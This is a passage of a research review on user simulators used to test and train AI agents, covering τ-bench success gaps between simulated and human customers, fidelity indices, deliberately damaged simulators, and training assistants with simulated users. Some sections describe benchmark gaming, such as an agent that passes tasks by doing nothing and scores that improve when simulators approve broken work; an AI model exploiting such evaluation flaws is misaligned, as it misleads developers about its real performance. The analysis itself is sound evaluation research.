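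These changes are hard to interpret because the team re-sorted the tasks after each one. With less polite customers, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which could easily happen by chance. If a task's true success rate is 60 percent, two sets of five runs under the same conditions will have different numbers of successes about three times out of four.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

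Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested a much wider range of simulators. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, with three people for each of the 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models simulated the customer, with a highest rate of 77.8 percent. The margin of error for the 495 human conversations is about four points, so chance can't account for the 14-point gap, although 77.8 percent is the most extreme result among many simulators.

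The conversations suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and an order number. The person playing the customer replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task where the agent found the wrong booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else the agent could do.

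The same differences appear in the overall figures. People wrote three words or fewer in 29 percent of their messages, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o. They used polite phrases in 15 percent of messages, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, and expressed uncertainty half as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o changed its approach or suggested an alternative more than twice as often as people did. Zhou and colleagues counted such behavior by searching for words and phrases, so these are rough measures. For example, a phrase like "let's try" counts as a change of approach whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

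Simulated customers can also be harder to serve than real ones. The study included four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model, UserLM-8B, sometimes started the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A developer could therefore match the 63.6 percent success rate seen with people by making the simulated customer more confused, without making it behave more like a person.

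### One score for fidelity

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + agreement of ratings) ÷ 6.

Here the calibration error is a fraction, so 8.1 points counts as 0.081. The first four components compare behavior, such as how often customers are polite or how much information they give at the start. For a behavior with frequency *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, the score is 200 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*). For politeness, frequencies of 49.0 percent in GPT-4o and 15.3 percent in people give a score of 48. The sixth component compares survey ratings that simulators and people gave to the same conversations.

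The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with a human ceiling of 92.7, which the team estimated by comparing the three groups of participants with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index is less helpful for choosing a simulator for a particular purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between two groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. A shop that wants to predict its agent's success rate should therefore prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite its lower index. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately. Other researchers have directly tested whether such scores detect a bad simulator.

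A simulator that reaches the human ceiling for calibration error might still have errors that the study was too small to detect. Each group of participants had one conversation per task, or about 33 per difficulty level if the tasks were evenly spread, so chance alone would produce differences of roughly eight to ten points between two groups.

### Instructions to behave more like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the simulator how people differ from it. On 50 tasks, they used a new prompt to instruct GPT-5-mini, the simulator, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

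| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite phrases | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

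The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, showed less emotion even though it was asked to show frustration, and predicted the agent's success much less accurately. A developer who checked only its politeness and how much information it shared early on would have accepted a worse simulator. The test covered only fifty tasks and one model, so it doesn't show that prompting can't work.

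### When the reward and the customer disagree

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33 percent of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to report success with either reward, and their ratings of the agent's efficiency and of the conversation as a whole were also nearly the same.

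Some disagreement is inevitable because the reward and the customer's verdict measure different things. Suppose Mei's agent refunds the bottle to a gift card and she doesn't mind. She would call that a success, but the database wouldn't match the answer key. If the agent breaks the shop's rules and processes both the return and the exchanges, she may be delighted, but the reward is correctly 0. When an agent politely refuses a request that the rules forbid, the customer may call the conversation a failure even though the reward is 1. Of the conversations that participants marked as failures for policy reasons, 81 percent received a reward of 1.

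The participants' answers and the reward therefore measure different things. Customers can't judge whether the agent followed rules they have never seen, but they can say whether they would use it again, which the reward doesn't measure. A shop needs to know both, especially if it intends to train an agent on the reward.

Asking a simulated customer for its opinion doesn't solve the problem, because its ratings differ from people's. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on completing the task but much higher on the experience. Its rating of how human the agent seemed differed from people's by 55 percent of the scale.

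### Do simulators overestimate or underestimate?

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators make the agent look better than it does with people. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers make the agent look worse than it does with people on the hardest tasks. The two results are compatible because the first is an average over all tasks and the second covers only the hardest ones.

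The choice of tasks also affects the average error. Seshadri and colleagues picked equal numbers from every difficulty level, but the full set of retail tasks contains a larger share of easy ones, as GPT-4o's success rate of 67.8 percent with a simulated customer shows. With participants from outside the United States, simulated customers consistently overestimated success on the easy tasks, so the average error would probably shift toward overestimation in the full benchmark. The sorting problem also exaggerates the contrast between levels, because simulated customers can only underestimate success on tasks where the agent never succeeded with them, and can only overestimate it on tasks where the agent always did.

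Both studies point to overestimation on average, by about 5 points for American participants in the first and by up to 14 points in the second. The studies used different agents, so these figures are not directly comparable. The finding of underestimation on hard tasks is based on three tasks and needs to be replicated.

### The participants were acting too

Participants in both studies were paid to play customers from written instructions and did not have the customers' problems themselves, so the human results also come from a kind of simulation.

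This probably makes the agent look worse than it would with real customers. A participant whose instructions mention a skateboard and a garden hose may forget the hose, and the agent then fails because the database doesn't match the answer key. A real customer who wants to exchange a hose is less likely to forget it, and if she changes her mind, the agent can follow her new request without being marked wrong.

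Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was solely at fault in 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulators, while the agent was solely at fault in 24 and 49 percent, respectively. Since roughly 55 percent of conversations with people and 50 percent of those with simulators failed, the agent's mistakes alone caused failure in about 13 percent of all conversations with people and 24 percent of all those with simulators. The samples are small and the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the agent's lower success rate with people was due more to what the customers did than to the agent performing worse.

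How much this weakens the studies depends on the kind of mistakes participants made. Real customers also misread questions, leave out details and give the wrong order number, and a good agent has to cope with that. But they don't forget parts of a script, because they don't have one. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role well. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labeled, the judge was usually right about those it accepted, but it rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject people whose behavior looked unusual, the remaining participants would resemble simulated customers more than the full group did.

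Acting may also have made people too patient. People paid to play a customer have less reason to get angry than someone with a real flight to catch. The studies may therefore overstate the difference in success rates and understate the difference in behavior.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, came somewhat closer to real use. Forty people looked for products such as a monitor or a hiking jacket, and a digital twin of each person did the same. The shopping was still hypothetical, but participants made their own choices, with no answer key to match. The twins scored an F1 of 0.9 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) at predicting whether people would choose to buy something, but they chose the same product as their human counterparts only about 2 percent of the time.

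But if 82 percent of people chose to buy, a null model that always buys would also have an F1 score of 0.9. The human ceiling for the second figure could be low as well, because two people with similar tastes, or even the same person on another day, might rarely pick the same jacket from Amazon's enormous selection.

### Faulty tasks

Other researchers have found serious faults in τ-bench itself. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing always achieves.

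The answer keys also contain mistakes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail task in which the key has an item exchanged for an identical one, although the rules require a different version. In an airline task, the key includes a $150 certificate that the rules don't allow. Some instructions are ambiguous, such as one to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a public ranking of agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because of such problems. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 version, includes corrections from Amazon's audit and other outside contributors.

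Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, but point out that people and simulators faced the same ones. This is a good reply for tasks that nobody can pass or everybody passes, because such tasks add equally to both success rates and make the difference look smaller. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, a 10-point gap on the rest would appear as 8 points overall.

Ambiguous instructions may also contribute to the gap. Yao and colleagues refined the instructions until simulated customers produced a single outcome, but never tried them on people. A language model may always interpret "the credit card" as the answer key expects, while people choose different cards. Conversations with people would then fail more often even if the agent did everything right. Repeating the comparison on the corrected tasks would show how much of the gap comes from ambiguous instructions.

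### What a ranking would need

Developers use τ-bench mainly to find out which of several agents is best, but neither study compared agents with people as the customers. Seshadri and colleagues used only GPT-4o as the agent. Zhou and colleagues tried a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five simulated customers but no people.

The simulator would still rank the agents correctly if its error were the same for each one, but the behavioral differences between simulated and real customers give some reason to doubt that. One agent may ask for a name, ZIP code and order number at once, while another asks for them one at a time and explains where to find each. Simulated customers who volunteer everything in their first message would make the two agents look equally good, even if people who answer in three words do much better with the second. If the error differs between agents, statistical calibration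 would need human conversations with each one.

As a practical compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulated customers to compare many agents, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same. People would then have to talk to at least the leading agents. If two agents succeed with about 60 percent of customers and differ by five percentage points, telling them apart reliably would take around 1,500 human conversations with each, three times as many as Zhou and colleagues collected in their whole study.

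## Whether validation measures detect a bad simulator

A developer who picks a simulated user by its fidelity score assumes that a worse simulator would have scored lower. One way to test this is to break a simulator on purpose and see whether its score falls. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, did this in ten different ways. (Hengguang Zhou led this study, while Xuhui Zhou led the one that produced the User-Sim Index.)

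### Replaying a session with a damaged user

The simulations started from recorded sessions in which real people worked with AI agents on web apps, games, documents and similar projects. For each session, a language model wrote a profile of the user that covered their goal, firm requirements, writing style and reasons for stopping. The simulated user sent the real user's opening message to a new agent, then continued the conversation based on the profile for up to 30 messages, checking the files the agent produced.

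Zhou and colleagues ran each session twice with the same agent, once with the normal simulator and once with a damaged one. For example, they changed a user's goal by rewriting the profile, so that a user who had wanted a court petition steered the agent toward a case analysis instead. Most of the damage imitates failures that other researchers had reported or that the team had seen in its own replays. Switching the user's language is so crude a change that any measure should detect it.

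### When a measure counts as noticing

Suppose a measure scores simulated users from 1 to 5. In five pairs of replays, the normal users score 4, 5, 3, 4 and 5, and the damaged ones score 3, 5, 4, 2 and 4. The paired win rate is

(pairs in which the normal user scores higher + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs,

which is (3 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.70. A measure that is blind to the damage would have a win rate of about 0.5.

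The measure detects the damage if the 95 percent confidence interval for the average drop in score lies entirely above zero. The average drop here is 0.6 points. With five pairs, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.0, so the measure fails. With 500 pairs in the same proportions, it runs from about 0.5 to 0.7, so the measure passes. The team had more than 500 pairs for several kinds of damage, so a measure could pass with a win rate only slightly above one half.

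Some measures, such as how often users report bugs, describe a whole population. For these, the team drew 100 sessions at random, compared the normal and damaged versions as groups, and repeated this 200 times. To count as detecting the damage, a measure had to score the normal group higher in about 97.5 percent of the draws. A suite of measures counted as detecting a kind of damage if any of its measures did so in either test.

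### What four earlier suites caught

The team adapted four existing suites, all built for other settings. One came from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which AI assistants tutored people in mathematics or helped them write documents. It tested how closely simulated users' messages resembled real ones, and whether assistants got similar ratings with simulated and real users. Describing each user's habits to the simulator raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring. GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations. Its ratings of the real tutoring conversations had a correlation of only 0.83 with people's own ratings, so the simulator had little room left to improve.

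*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced another suite, turning 109 recorded programming sessions into tests for coding agents. It measured how many of the original user's requests the simulated user made, and how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. VISTA, a simulation toolkit, checks whether a simulated user stays consistent with its profile, knowledge and goal. The fourth suite was the User-Sim Index.

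| Damage | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Steers toward a different product | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Requirements removed | Stops enforcing firm requirements | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts work despite errors | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Early stopping | Sends at most half as many messages as the real user | Missed | Missed | Caught |
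| Changed style | Writes in a contrasting style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening message | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Debugging help | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Early disclosure | States every requirement in two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Inherited grudge | Distrusts every agent because the original one disappointed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
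| Favoritism | Excuses one particular agent's mistakes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Total caught** | | **6** | **5** | **6** |

The User-Sim Index caught none of the ten. A new suite that Zhou and colleagues designed caught all of them.

Favoritism is hard to catch because a forgiving simulated user can be believable in every conversation. It shows only when someone compares how simulated users treat different agents. It matters a great deal to a developer choosing between agents, because it can make the wrong one rank first.

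When the team combined each suite's measures into one score, users who approved broken work usually scored higher than normal users. The normal users' win rates were 0.34 with SimulatorArena's measures, 0.37 with VISTA's and 0.29 with SWE-Together's. When the team compared whole groups, almost every group of approving users outscored almost every normal group. A developer who chose the simulator with the highest combined score would have chosen the one that accepts broken work.

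The way the team adapted the suites explains part of this. Wu and colleagues count corrections to grade the agent and use a separate measure to judge the simulated user. Dou and colleagues likewise collect ratings of the assistant and compare them with people's ratings. In the adapted versions, few corrections and high ratings count in the simulator's favor, so a user who never complains is bound to do well. This can't explain VISTA's result, since its measures grade the simulated user, and all three scored the approving one higher.

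### Damage that brings a simulator closer to people

A damaged simulator can also resemble real users more closely than the normal one does. The normal simulator sent more messages per session than real users did, so cutting its sessions short made their length more realistic and raised some of the new suite's population scores. The increase is arguably correct for a measure that compares simulated users with people, even though the sessions ended too early.

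Validation may miss simulated users who approve broken work in the same way. Suppose real users tell the agent to go ahead in 40 percent of their messages, normal simulated users in 30 percent, and approving ones in 70 percent. A group in which a quarter of the simulated users approve everything then matches real users exactly (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40). The new suite's measure of what users do followed this pattern. It gave better scores to groups with 10 to 50 percent damaged replays than to groups with none, and it rejected only groups in which every replay was damaged. A developer could therefore improve this score by adding some simulated users who accept anything.

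### Three levels of fidelity

The new suite measures fidelity at three levels, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

The ranking level tests whether simulated users put agents in the right order. A language model labels each message, for example as accepting, correcting or rejecting the agent's work. An agent gains points for acceptances and completed sessions and loses them for corrections and rejections. Zhou and colleagues ranked nine agents this way and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

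Population-level measures compare simulated and real users as groups on their mix of actions, statistics such as message length, how much more often they respond negatively after an error, and how much of the information comes from them rather than the agent. Individual-level measures check whether each replay preserves the original user's goal, requirements and manner, including their standards for accepting work.

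| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New profile method, Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 | **70** |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | **57** | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| New profile method, Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** | 64 |
| New profile method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator performs best at every level. A simulated user can keep a person's goal and tone but fail to notice differences between agents. In one pair of replays, the user asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, while the other delivered only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". But errors that affect every agent equally don't change how the agents rank.

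The differences in the table are less reliable than they look. At the ranking level, the SimulatorArena simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs formed by the nine agents in the same order as real users did, and the Sonnet 5 simulator put 26, a difference of only four pairs. At the individual level, the team's own simulators have an advantage because their profiles list the goals, requirements and habits that this level checks.

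### How much ten out of ten is worth

Zhou and colleagues designed their suite in response to the failures that the others missed, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch an eleventh failure. A fairer test would use simulators that another team damages in new ways after the suite is final.

The detection rule also favors suites with many measures, and the new suite has eight main ones. If none of them responded to damage and their errors were independent, at least one would still appear to detect damage by chance about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.975<sup>8</sup>), compared with 2.5 percent for a single measure. Comparing two sets of undamaged replays would show how often each suite falsely detects damage.

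The User-Sim Index caught none of the kinds of damage in the test. It had only one measure there, which the team could apply only to groups. When the simulated users' writing style changed, the index rated the normal group better in 91 percent of the draws, but that still counted as a miss. The restriction to groups explains only part of the index's failure, since the other suites would have caught some damage even if judged on groups alone. SimulatorArena's would have caught five kinds, VISTA's four and SWE-Together's three.

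The new suite was slightly better at detecting favoritism. Its agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.04, while the equivalent measure based on SimulatorArena's ratings fell by 0.03, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. The same language model labeled the reactions for both the simulated ranking and the reference, so any consistent mistakes it makes could inflate their agreement. All eight researchers are affiliated with Arena, a company that publishes rankings of AI models, so they have an interest in how people judge such rankings, though the other suites' failures are still real.

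A measure that detects damage across hundreds of replays may still be useless for identifying which individual replays are damaged. With a threshold that let through 5 percent of the damaged replays, the new suite's best measure kept only 10 percent of the normal ones, so a developer who used it to clean a collection of simulated conversations would discard nearly all of them.

Reading the conversations doesn't reliably reveal a bad simulator either. Human raters who saw a normal and a damaged replay side by side identified the damaged one 56 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). Their accuracy was only 68 percent even when the user had switched languages. This weakens a result from Wu and colleagues, whose annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46 percent of comparisons.

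### Breaking the instructions without changing the score

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checks whether simulated customers obey their instructions, as the earlier audits of τ-bench did, using 375 tasks from the same family of benchmarks. A language model turned each task's private instructions into a few yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the customer waits for a question before giving her phone number. The simulator's score is the share of conversations in which it meets every criterion. This standard is strict because a simulated customer with six criteria and an independent 97 percent chance of meeting each one would meet all six in only 83 percent of conversations.

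When seven language models took turns playing the customer with the same agent, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. In 24.4 percent of the successful conversations, the customer broke at least one instruction.

The most common failure was giving information too early. One simulated telecom customer opened the conversation with his name and phone number, although his instructions told him to wait until the agent asked. Jain and Sandhu found 480 such failures, which lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer, with 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

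Early disclosure barely affects the agent's score because the agent ends up with the same information either way, but it does reduce the agent's work. In successful conversations with customers who disclosed too much, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and asked fewer questions. The agent can therefore pass without asking for what it needs, even if the task was meant to test that, and a developer who looks only at success rates would not notice.

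A real caller might well begin with her name and number, so early disclosure isn't necessarily unrealistic. The judge that Jain and Sandhu used also misses some failures. The software's records showed that the simulated customer skipped a required action on the simulated phone in 54 telecom conversations, but the judge passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them. Where software keeps such records, developers can check them instead of relying on a judge.

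### No record of the right reply

Instructions and recordings cover only part of what a simulated user has to do. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes this problem in recorded programming sessions. Suppose a user complained that the agent saved a change to the project's history too early. If a new agent waits, the complaint no longer makes sense, but the recording doesn't contain what the user would have written instead.

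Some apparent simulator failures are hard to judge. In one of the sessions that Zhou and colleagues replayed, a beginner who wanted to start a YouTube channel asked the agent for ideas and settled on alternate history. The simulated user, talking to a different agent, chose internet mysteries. It got full marks on VISTA's goal measure and SWE-Together's measure of repeated requests, while the new suite recorded a major change of goal. But the user had no topic at the start, and a real person might also have chosen differently after hearing different suggestions.

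*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assistant on the path of a recorded conversation, so each simulated reply can be compared with a real one. This can't show how the simulated user would react to a new assistant, but it does show a difference between sounding human and resembling a particular human. On one dataset, the team replaced the full description of a user's aims and manner with a topic of a few words. A language-model judge then picked the simulated user as the human in 84 percent of comparisons, up from 62 percent, but the simulated user's similarity to the actual user fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

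Kim and colleagues instead use the one thing a recording reveals about a different agent, namely what the user objected to. They replayed 89 sessions with an agent that repeated the actions the user had disliked and with another that avoided them. A faithful simulated user should make the second agent look better. Each replay received the score

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1),

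where both message counts leave out the opening request. If an agent meets 80 percent of the goals and the real user sent five messages, the score is 120 when the simulated user sends three and 60 when it sends seven.

With a simulator that tracks what the user wants and under what conditions, the better-behaved agent won 52 sessions, lost 23 and tied 14, a win rate of 66.3 percent if ties count as half a win. With three other simulators, the win rate was between 51 and 56 percent, which could easily be chance. One of the three, SWE-Together's simulator, can choose when to send the recorded user's messages but has to stay close to their content and order. In 96 percent of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in.

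This test covers only objections that appear in the recordings, and Kim and colleagues built their simulator from the same recordings. If a new agent does something that the user never reacted to, the simulated user ignores it.

The person in the recording could supply some of the missing replies. Kim and colleagues had 16 programmers read replays of their own sessions, run with new agents. The programmers marked 49 percent of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38 percent as partly like them and 13 percent as not like them. But they judged the replies after reading them, and people may accept a plausible message they would never have sent. A stricter test would have them write their own reply before seeing the simulated one.

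## Assistants trained with simulated users and tested with real ones

Developers can't check a simulated user message by message against recordings, because no recording contains a user's reply to an assistant that didn't exist yet. If they want the simulator for training, they can instead train an assistant with it and have real people use that assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, May 2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, kept the rest of the training the same, and asked 283 people to compare the results.

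### The training loop

The assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. Each practice conversation had a goal taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. One goal was to turn a website into a PDF. Only the simulated user was given the goal, and each side could send up to five messages.

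Two other language models then read the conversation and the goal, and each scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of their scores was the reward. For every goal, the assistant had five separate conversations, and the training procedure compared them:

advantage = (score − average of the five scores) ÷ standard deviation of the five scores.

If the scores are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the best conversation has an advantage of about 1.4 and the worst about −1.4. Training then makes the assistant's messages in the best conversation more likely and those in the worst less likely. All the messages in a conversation share one advantage, so a clumsy message in a good conversation becomes more likely too. A full training run used about 100,000 conversations.

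### Two kinds of simulated user

The first simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a human user who starts with vague requests, puts in little effort and makes occasional mistakes. Most developers who train assistants with simulated users use this method because it requires no human data.

Suh and colleagues built the second simulator by fine-tuning the same model, or training it further, on about 270,000 WildChat conversations. The model learned to predict the user's next message or whether the user would stop. The two simulators differed most clearly at the end of a conversation. The role-playing simulator almost never ended one, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped where the real user had.

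### What people preferred

Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two assistants, without knowing which was which. Both assistants answered every message, the participant picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from that answer for at least five rounds. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

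| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs. original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale. People did not reliably notice a difference, though the interval leaves room for a small improvement. They did notice an improvement after training with the fine-tuned simulator, but still preferred the original assistant about two times in five.

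The participants described the better assistant's writing as more personal and more attentive to what they had said. Some found it too long when they wanted something short.

However, the human comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning the simulator. The role-playing simulator wrote its own opening messages, whereas every conversation with the fine-tuned simulator began with a real user's message from WildChat. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was therefore trained on more realistic requests as well as more realistic replies. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with role-playing simulators that used real openings, but left those assistants out of the human study.

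The side-by-side design has a drawback too. The conversation always continued from the preferred answer, so each assistant often had to build on the other's work. An assistant that asked a good question early might therefore not get credit for it later.

### The benchmark results

WildBench, an existing benchmark, contains 1,024 real conversations held out from the public release of WildChat. The assistant writes the final reply in each conversation, and three language models that were not used in the training vote on whether the reply satisfies a checklist of about 11 items.

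| Training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing simulator, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing simulator, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-playing one is 7.9 percentage points. Real openings account for 3.0 points. Personas, which told the simulated user to be impatient, make typing errors or ask side questions, add 1.1. That leaves 3.8 points for learning from real users' later messages. The proportions may differ in the human study, but the openings probably also contributed to the 57.3 percent win rate there.

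The last row of the table is effectively a baseline with no simulated user. The assistant saw a real conversation up to some user message, wrote the next reply and received a score for it. It did about as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and better than all the assistants trained with role-playing ones. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favors this method because the benchmark also consists of writing one reply to a fixed conversation. When they tested both assistants in full conversations with five different simulators, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher each time, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. They did not compare the two with real users, so although the study shows that a poor simulated user can waste a training run, it has not established that training with a good one benefits real users more than training without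 one.

The benchmark gaps also depended on the task. The assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the plain role-playing simulator differed by 12.9 points on creative writing, but the difference was not statistically significant on mathematics or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The human study used only writing tasks, so its win rates probably overstate the difference people would notice in other kinds of work.

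A larger model did not make role-playing more useful. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter simulator with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the share of satisfied checklist items from 57.7 to 59.2 percent, a difference that could be chance. With fine-tuned simulators, the share rose from 60.7 percent at 7 billion parameters to 61.5 at 14 billion and 64.8 at 32 billion, and the last increase was clear. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user, whereas fine-tuning gives it a target that it can match more accurately.

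A similar experiment found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of simulator. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, starting every conversation with a real opening. On WildBench, the assistant satisfied 28.8 percent of checklist items before training, 39.8 percent after training with a role-playing simulator and 40.6 percent after training with a fine-tuned one. Training with either simulator therefore produced nearly all of the improvement, and the fine-tuned one was only 0.8 points better. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant of the same size with real openings, the fine-tuned simulator was 5.1 points better (42.9 percent against 37.8). Naous and colleagues used simulators with only 4 billion parameters and rewarded each reply separately, either of which might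 explain the smaller gap. They didn't test their assistants with people.

### Why predictable users are poor practice

An assistant can only learn to handle situations that come up in training, and those depend on how the user replies. A model playing the user tends to reply clearly and cooperatively, so most of its conversations with the assistant are similar.

Suppose that one in ten messages from real users is a bare complaint such as "no, not that", but a role-playing model writes only one such message in a thousand. Over four follow-up messages, a real user will complain at least once in 34 percent of conversations (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>), and the simulated user in 0.4 percent. Training can favor a good response to a complaint only when the conversation contains one, so simulated users give it about 85 times fewer chances than real users would.

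Mistakes also build up. If the assistant misunderstands the complaint, the user's next message will be even less like anything it has practiced on. Suh and colleagues saw signs of this in longer conversations. They tested two trained assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, and both scored lower as conversations went on, but the one trained with a role-playing simulator declined faster. Neither assistant's scores changed much when the role-playing simulator played the user.

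Researchers had encountered this problem earlier in a cooperative cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues trained an AI player with a model that imitated recorded human play. According to Suh and colleagues, this player could cooperate with real people, whereas AI players trained with one another can settle on conventions that no human partner would guess.

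### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Human studies are slow, so Suh and colleagues also tried a substitute, in which an assistant trained with one simulator talks to another. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
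| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would conclude that the two trained assistants are equally good. With the fine-tuned simulators, the better assistant scores almost 10 points higher. This is also true of the simulator in the last row, which was not used to train either assistant and was fine-tuned on later conversations with newer OpenAI models.

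Suh and colleagues conclude that testing across simulators can stand in for testing with people. Their cross-simulator tests reproduced the human preference between the two trained assistants. But the fine-tuned simulators also put the assistant trained with role-playing about 12 points above the original, an improvement that people did not see. The same two judges provided both these scores and the training reward, so part of the 12 points may reflect what those judges tend to score highly. An unfamiliar simulator can reveal that one assistant learned less than another, but this result gives little reason to trust its scores as evidence that an assistant has improved.

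*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of test. It presents a user simulator trained on millions of real user messages and on 2,155 conversations in which people also reported why they wrote what they did and how they reacted to the assistant. The researchers then trained the simulator to act out 13 kinds of difficult behavior they had found in those conversations, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned or adding requirements halfway through.

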